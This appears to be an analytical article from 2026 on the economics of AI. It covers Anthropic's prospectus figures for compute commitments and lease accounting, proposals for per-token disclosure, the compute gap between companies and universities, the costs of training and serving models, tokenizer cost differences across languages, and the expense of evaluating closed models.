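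Much of the press coverage concentrated on what Anthropic has promised to spend in future, and the published totals are hard to reconcile.

| Source | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Dina, September 29 | At least $518 billion | Infrastructure from six partners over a decade, in the draft |
| Forlini, October 26 | $542 billion to $567 billion | $417 billion of deals starting in 2026 and 2027, and later capacity |
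| Parekh, October 28 | About $800 billion | Commitments by partner, including equipment leases through Broadcom |
| Sacra, on the November 2 amendment | $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases, including leases that have not started |

*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, by the *Fortune* writer Tully (2026), gives another figure in its headline, $441 billion. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, reached the $800 billion figure by adding up the amounts for each partner. The figures differ partly because some include leases and others don't, and partly because Anthropic kept signing deals. Its agreements with Elon Musk's companies were worth up to $84.5 billion in the September draft and up to $120.5 billion in the October prospectus.

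These totals are commitments to future spending, not costs that Anthropic has already incurred. A promise to buy computing in 2030 becomes an expense in 2030, when the supplier delivers it. Of the $895.4 billion, only $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and about half falls due after 2030. Some of it may never become an expense, since Anthropic can cancel certain deals. The commitments still matter for judging risk. According to Dina, about 80% of the $518 billion either can't be cancelled or must be paid however little computing Anthropic uses. Adding the commitments to the expenses they later become would count the same computing twice.

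Leasing creates a less obvious problem because it changes when computing costs are recorded. Until recently, Anthropic mostly bought computing as a service from cloud companies and recorded the expense as the capacity became available. It is now leasing more equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with Broadcom. Strauss and O'Reilly compare the accounting to that of an oil company, which records a new well as an asset and spreads its cost over later years.

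Suppose a developer pays $100 million a year for five years. If it is buying a cloud service, its computing expense is $100 million every year. If it is leasing machines and the accounts treat the lease as a purchase on credit, the developer first works out what the five payments are worth today. At an assumed interest rate of 8%, that is about $399 million. It then charges a fifth of this, $80 million, to each year, and adds interest on what it still owes:

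| | Cloud service | Lease: equipment | Lease: interest | Lease: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $100 million | $80 million | $32 million | $112 million |
| Year 5 | $100 million | $80 million | $7 million | $87 million |
| All five years | $500 million | $399 million | $101 million | $500 million |

The developer pays the same amount either way, but with the lease it reports more of the cost in the earlier years. It may also leave the interest out of computing expense, because companies usually report interest separately. Reported computing expense would then fall by 20% even though nothing had become cheaper. As Anthropic leases more, its compute cost per dollar of revenue may fall partly for this reason, and comparisons with 2025 will become less reliable.

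### The proposal to report tokens

Strauss and O'Reilly, who run the AI Disclosures Project, argue that the accounts still omit the information investors most need. Anthropic charges by the token for most of its usage-based sales but does not report how many tokens its models processed for customers, or its revenue and cost per token. It also does not report how much of its contracted capacity suppliers have delivered, or how much is in use.

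Strauss and O'Reilly want developers of frontier models to report volumes, average prices and unit costs, as oil and gas producers do. The US Securities and Exchange Commission makes those producers disclose how much they extract, the average price they receive and the average cost of producing a barrel of oil or the equivalent in gas, all with common definitions. For AI developers, the first step would be a common definition of a token. Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic to an airline that leases its planes, because it has to pay for capacity whether or not customers use it. Total revenue and total expense don't show whether a bad quarter came from unused capacity or low prices. Volumes and unit costs would help, and Anthropic's filing will probably set the pattern for other developers that sell shares.

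They also want more detail on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell computing to Anthropic and bring in more than 40% of its revenue through their cloud marketplaces. They think existing rules could largely cover this, but that reporting on tokens would need a new standard.

I think the biggest weakness of the oil comparison is that a token is not much like a barrel.

Even if all developers counted tokens the same way, the cost of producing one would depend on the model. According to Sacra, Anthropic charges $10 per million output tokens for Sonnet 5.5 and $50 for Fable 5.1, and less for input tokens. If a small model costs $1 per million tokens to run and a large one costs $5, a developer with 80% of its volume on the small model has an average cost of $1.80 per million. If customers shift to an even split, the average rises to $3.00, although neither model has become more expensive to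 run. Oil companies can convert gas into barrels of oil equivalent by its energy content, but there is no similar way to convert one model's tokens into another's.

Reporting each model separately would fix the problem with the average but expose more commercial information. A rival that knew Anthropic's cost per token would know how far it could cut prices before Anthropic started losing money, and large customers could use the same number in negotiations. Oil producers face less of this risk because they sell at close to a world price. Disclosure is also risky for Anthropic because its main suppliers compete with it. Forlini reports that Anthropic's prospectus already warns that they may "gain insight" into its business. Publishing the figures once a year, some months late, would reduce the harm but also make them less useful to investors.

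The same chips can serve customers at busy times and run experiments at quiet ones, so a developer has to decide whether to count idle hours as a cost of serving customers or of research. The reported cost per token is higher if they count toward serving customers. Two honest companies with identical machines could therefore report quite different numbers unless the standard also fixed how to allocate idle time.

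These objections are stronger against requiring a single cost per token than against requiring companies to report volumes or the share of capacity in use. A more modest requirement would have companies report computing expense for research separately from computing expense for serving customers. They would still need a rule for dividing the expense of shared chips, but the MiniMax and Z.ai filings suggest that companies can disclose enough for such a split without revealing the cost of any one product.

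### The cost of a single model

Even that split would not show what a model cost. Accounts cover a company over a period, while work on a model may start in one year and end in another, and many experiments contribute to several models or to none. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs account for a minority of research compute. It is also unclear what counts as one model. Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as separate products, but Sacra describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards, so any division of the training cost between them would be arbitrary.

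A developer's accounts can at least set an upper limit on what it spent on computing to train a model. MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute between January and September 2025, so a model it trained entirely in those months can't have used more than that. For a small developer, this limit is a useful check on outside estimates. Anthropic's limit for the first nine months of 2026 is $18.8 billion, which includes the cost of serving its customers and is far too high to test an estimate for any particular model.

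## Who can afford to build and to use models

Universities once led the development of large machine-learning models, but companies overtook them years before chatbots became popular. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) found that firms' share of deep-learning papers grew faster after 2012. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) examined 650 notable models and found that company-only teams trained about 81% of the large ones (the top quarter by computation) in 2022. By 2024, companies produced nearly 90% of notable models, and Epoch AI could identify none from a university, according to figures cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026).

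### Who has the chips

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024 about the hardware they could use. A typical respondent could run an experiment on four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting cloud machines. One professor's college had only four consumer graphics cards in a desktop computer, while a Swiss respondent expected to share 10,000 H100 GPUs with the country's other universities. The team recruited respondents through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, so the percentages are rough.

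Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, got a similar number from a much larger sample. They used a language model to extract hardware details from 5,889 papers that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024, all on large general-purpose models, and they surveyed 229 first authors. The median paper used four GPUs, but a few used very large clusters, which raised the mean to 46. Only about 17% of papers reported how many GPUs they used. Among papers that could be compared with their authors' survey answers, 46% of authors had used more GPUs than the paper reported.

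A median of four doesn't mean that four is enough. Only 13% of the papers studied pretraining, the long first stage of training, and people without a cluster presumably choose questions that fit their hardware. It is also unclear how much a researcher gains from extra computing. Hao and colleagues found that citations rose modestly with the number of GPUs and more clearly with their total speed, but rich institutions also have famous names and wide networks, which may attract citations too. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), which covers leading conferences on language processing, reaches the conclusion in its title.

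The leading developers' hardware is on another scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025, counting every chip as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
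| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The median estimates for the five developers add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by then. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of these were running, and the five developers had 38% of them. If it takes six months, only 12 million were running, and the developers' share was 51%. Epoch AI concludes that the five probably had less than half.

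The OpenAI figure is the most reliable. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts, and Epoch AI used the mix of chips Nvidia was selling to estimate how many chips that power would run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also gives a second estimate, 1.64 million, based on OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending. The Google and Meta figures depend on guesses about how each parent company divides its chips between frontier AI and other uses.

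Newcomers can't simply use the other half, because much of it already runs advertising systems, smaller developers' models and other companies' cloud services. The leaders' share also seems to be growing. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025, while the world's total tripled.

### Building below the frontier

Most people who want their own model don't need to train one from scratch. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can download, run and further train the models. Fully open models also come with their training data and code. Hao and colleagues found that Meta's open-weight Llama models were the most used in their sample.

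*Buy versus Build an LLM* lists GPU-hours for several such projects. The dollar figures below are based on a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, which is probably low for Apertus because its makers used the newer H200 chip.

| Model | What the hours cover | GPU-hours | At $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B | Adapting a Llama model to Southeast Asian languages | 76,160 | $152,000 |
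| Llama-Nemotron | Reinforcement learning only | 140,000 | $280,000 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Training from scratch | 1.376 million | $2.75 million |
| Apertus-70B | Training from scratch | About 6 million | About $12 million |

Adapting an existing model to make SEA-LION took roughly one eightieth of the chip time needed to train Apertus from scratch. Both models have 70 billion parameters.

The same list gives a cost for Gemma-SEA-LION-9B that is too low to cover all its training. It reports 1,350 H100-hours, or $2,700, alongside about 200 billion tokens of further training. That much training takes about 1.1 × 10²² operations by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. An H100 running at its full 16-bit speed for 1,350 hours completes less than half of that. The hours probably cover only a short final stage, about a week on eight chips. The figures for the larger SEA-LION model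 are plausible, with an implied utilisation of 31%.

The Olmo models come from Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that about 56 days passed between the start of training on 1,024 H100s and the evaluation of the finished 32-billion-parameter model. Measuring elapsed time is stricter than adding up successful runs, because it includes at least a day lost to instability during reinforcement learning. A researcher with four H100s would need about 39 years for the same work.

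*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports about 13.2 million GPU-hours for the whole Olmo 3 series, of which the final training runs took 1.49 million, or 11%. That is close to the shares Denain and Wu estimated for commercial developers, although theirs are shares of spending rather than hours. The total also combines hours on different types of chip. About 4.9 million were on AMD chips in Frontier, a US government supercomputer, which the team used to generate synthetic training data.

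Anyone who builds on Olmo can skip many of those hours because Ai2 publishes the resulting data and methods, but someone still has to pay for the next round of work. Ai2 received $152 million from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia to build open AI infrastructure, about 55 times the rental cost of the Olmo 3 run.

A cheaper route also means accepting a model that is behind the most capable ones. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of hacking skills, six to seven months behind the best closed models. A lag of six months may hardly matter to a hospital or ministry that wants a model in its own language, but it matters much more to a company that sells access to the best model available.

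### Money, chips, staff or data?

A run like Olmo 3's costs $2.75 million, which a government or a medium-sized company could afford but most university departments could not. Allen and Taufer examined 146 American universities with the highest level of research activity. In the 2024 financial year, median spending on computing research was $6.1 million at universities in states that get special federal help to build up research, and $14.9 million at universities in other states. One Olmo run would cost 45% of the first amount and 18% of the second. Grants have also become harder to win. The National Science Foundation funded 19% of proposals in the 2025 financial year, down from 26% the year before.

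A department that had the money would still need about a thousand linked chips for two months. Among Khandelwal's respondents, 41% said their institution's cluster could not run one job across several machines, and one described waiting two to three days for a GPU. Renting is possible but expensive. Khandelwal and colleagues priced a machine with eight A100s at under $200,000 to buy, excluding electricity and upkeep, and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. Supply has since tightened, and Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that GPU-hour prices had risen about 30% that year.

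Public computing helps researchers and educators, mostly at a smaller scale. The pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program that gives researchers access to computing, supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. On the older national systems, the most research-intensive universities accounted for about 71% of users and three-quarters of computing time from 2014 to 2023, so free access alone did not spread use evenly.

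Staff can cost more than the final training run. Cottier and colleagues assumed that a full-time researcher costs $330,000 a year, so ten would cost $3.3 million. Universities pay less, but they then have to keep people whom companies want to hire. Data seems to be the smallest barrier to building a text model below the frontier. *Apertus* describes models trained only on openly available data, about 15 trillion tokens, excluding material from website owners who object to such use. The Olmo team's 4.9 million hours of data generation suggest that a shortage of good data can increase the need for chips.

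Cost alone keeps almost everyone from building frontier models. The Grok 4 training run, for example, cost an estimated $490 million. Below the frontier, the hardest things to get are probably a large block of connected chips and people who know how to use it.

### What a token costs to produce

Using a model is much cheaper than building one, but the cost never stops. A provider can work out the cost of a token from three numbers:

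cost per million tokens = price per GPU-hour ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600 × share of time in use) × 1,000,000

Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour and produces 1,000 tokens a second. If it is busy for the whole hour, it produces 3.6 million tokens, at $0.56 per million. If requests keep it busy only 30% of the time, the provider still pays $2 an hour but gets 1.08 million tokens, at $1.85 per million.

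The 1,000 tokens a second are a total over many users. A chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each step of an answer, but it can use one reading to advance dozens of answers at once. Grouping requests therefore raises the total output but slows each person's reply. Only a provider with many customers can fill these groups all day.

A university that hosted a model on eight chips for its own staff would pay about $11,700 a month if the chips cost $2 an hour each. If the staff used a million tokens a day, each million would cost about $390, far above the $10 per million output tokens that Anthropic charges for Sonnet 5.5. Self-hosting may still be worthwhile for privacy or control over the model, but it saves money only with heavy use or a model small enough to run on one cheap chip.

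The price of a GPU-hour comes mostly from buying equipment. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. To compare the two, it spreads the up-front cost over the life of the equipment and adds a return for investors. Each dollar spent on servers and network then adds 24 cents to the annual cost, and each dollar spent on the building adds 13 cents. The total is about $8.5 billion a year, of which servers make up 60%.

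Operating costs are about a tenth of that total. Epoch AI assumes that the equipment draws 71% of its maximum power, that cooling and other overheads add 14%, and that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. That comes to 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours and about $590 million a year. Cheaper electricity would lower the cost of a token by a few per cent at most. Keeping the chips busy affects that cost far more, because an idle data centre costs nearly as much as a working one.

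Epoch AI's model uses Nvidia's GB200 servers, which need about 2,090 watts per chip, so one gigawatt supports roughly 480,000 chips. Dividing $8.5 billion by the number of chip-hours gives an owner's cost per chip-hour.

| Assumed life of the servers | Annual cost | Cost per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $13 billion | $3.10 |
| Epoch AI's main estimate | $8.5 billion | $2.03 |
| 7 years | $7 billion | $1.67 |

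A company that owns a new data centre may get its computing for less than half of what someone renting an H100 at $2 an hour pays. A GB200 chip has about 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100, so the equivalent of one H100-hour costs the owner about 80 cents. The comparison uses peak speeds and a hypothetical data centre, and another Epoch AI estimate of the up-front cost is higher, at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power.

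### Prices and bills

List prices are a poor guide to these costs. Two developers could charge the same price even if one's costs were several times the other's. At a price of $10, the 40% and 85% gross margins reported for Anthropic imply costs of $6 and $1.50. Large customers also negotiate discounts. When a customer buys through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, the cloud company takes a share of the revenue. For Anthropic, that share is 20% to 40% of revenue from such sales, according to Epoch AI's documentation.

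The price users pay for a given level of ability has fallen sharply. Epoch AI found that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though the size of the drop varied by task. It also found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within about a year.

Renting an H100 chip on a one-year contract cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024, but rents rose in 2026. Providers can absorb some of the increase through greater efficiency. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work, so even with rent 30% higher, the cost of each unit of work would fall by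 about a quarter.

A user's bill is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens, and the number of tokens has grown faster than the price has fallen. A short answer of 500 tokens at $30 per million costs 1.5 cents. An agent that uses 2 million tokens on a programming task at $3 per million costs $6, which is 400 times as much even though the price per token is a tenth as high. The user gets far more for the $6, but someone with a fixed budget can afford fewer such tasks than short answers.

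OpenAI's own researchers are an extreme example. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, valued the median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported. OpenAI's figure for mid-August was just over $600, according to Fortune (2026). This fourfold rise in about two months fits Epoch AI's finding that the spending was doubling roughly every month. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day.

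Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000, nearly twice what Cottier and colleagues assumed a researcher costs. But the $2,400 is at list prices, and OpenAI pays only its own cost of running the models, which may be much lower. An outside laboratory working the same way would have to pay close to the full price. If the agents give OpenAI's researchers a real advantage, the gap in access now affects how people do research as well as which models they can train.

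### The same text in different languages

Providers that charge by the token charge more for the same text in some languages than in others. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, has a fixed vocabulary of common pieces. Its makers choose those pieces by how often they occur in a sample of text, and the sample is usually mostly English. The tokenizer may therefore split a Burmese word into many tokens.

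*Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) ran translations of the same sentences through a range of tokenizers and found that the number of tokens differed by up to 15 times between languages. Even for models that read single characters or bytes, some pairs of languages differed by more than four times, partly because the standard encoding uses one byte for an English letter and up to three for a letter in many other scripts. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's paid service in 22 languages. It found that speakers of many of them paid more and got worse results, and that these speakers often live where the service is already harder to afford.

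At a flat price per token, cost is proportional to the number of tokens. If a report takes 10,000 tokens in English and 40,000 in another language, then at $10 per million output tokens it costs 10 cents in English and 40 cents in the other language. The second version also takes four times as long to generate and uses four times as much of the model's context, the amount of text it can handle at once.

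Tokenizer vocabularies have grown since those studies, which should narrow the gap. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists about 131,000 entries for Apertus, 201,000 for OpenAI's gpt-oss and 256,000 for Gemma-SEA-LION-9B, against roughly 100,000 for the tokenizer OpenAI used with GPT-4. The 2023 ratios are therefore a poor guide to the price of using a current model. A model trained on many languages, as Apertus was on about 1,800, can handle a language well and still need many tokens to write it.

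### What it costs to test a model

Outside researchers pay these prices whenever they test a closed model. The bill is easy to estimate:

cost of a test = questions × attempts at each × tokens per attempt × price per token

A test with 1,000 questions, five attempts at each and answers of 500 tokens produces 2.5 million tokens. At $50 per million, the price Anthropic charged for output from Fable 5.1, the test costs $125. If the model reasons for 20,000 tokens before each answer, the cost rises to about $5,000. Repeating that test in ten languages would cost about $50,000, or more if some languages need more tokens to express the same text.

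The cost of testing models varies widely. Testing one Mistral model in *Lumen-bench* cost about $15, and all the testing in *M3Kang* cost about $10,600. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. At that rate, 100 tasks would cost $300,000, more than most academic groups could afford to spend on checking the result.

Agents will probably make independent testing even more expensive. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Dividing the $2,400 by 5.7 suggests that a day of agent work costs about $420, though this mixes an average with a median. At that rate, a test with 100 day-long tasks and five attempts at each would cost about $210,000 at list prices, not including the cost of writing the tasks and grading the answers.
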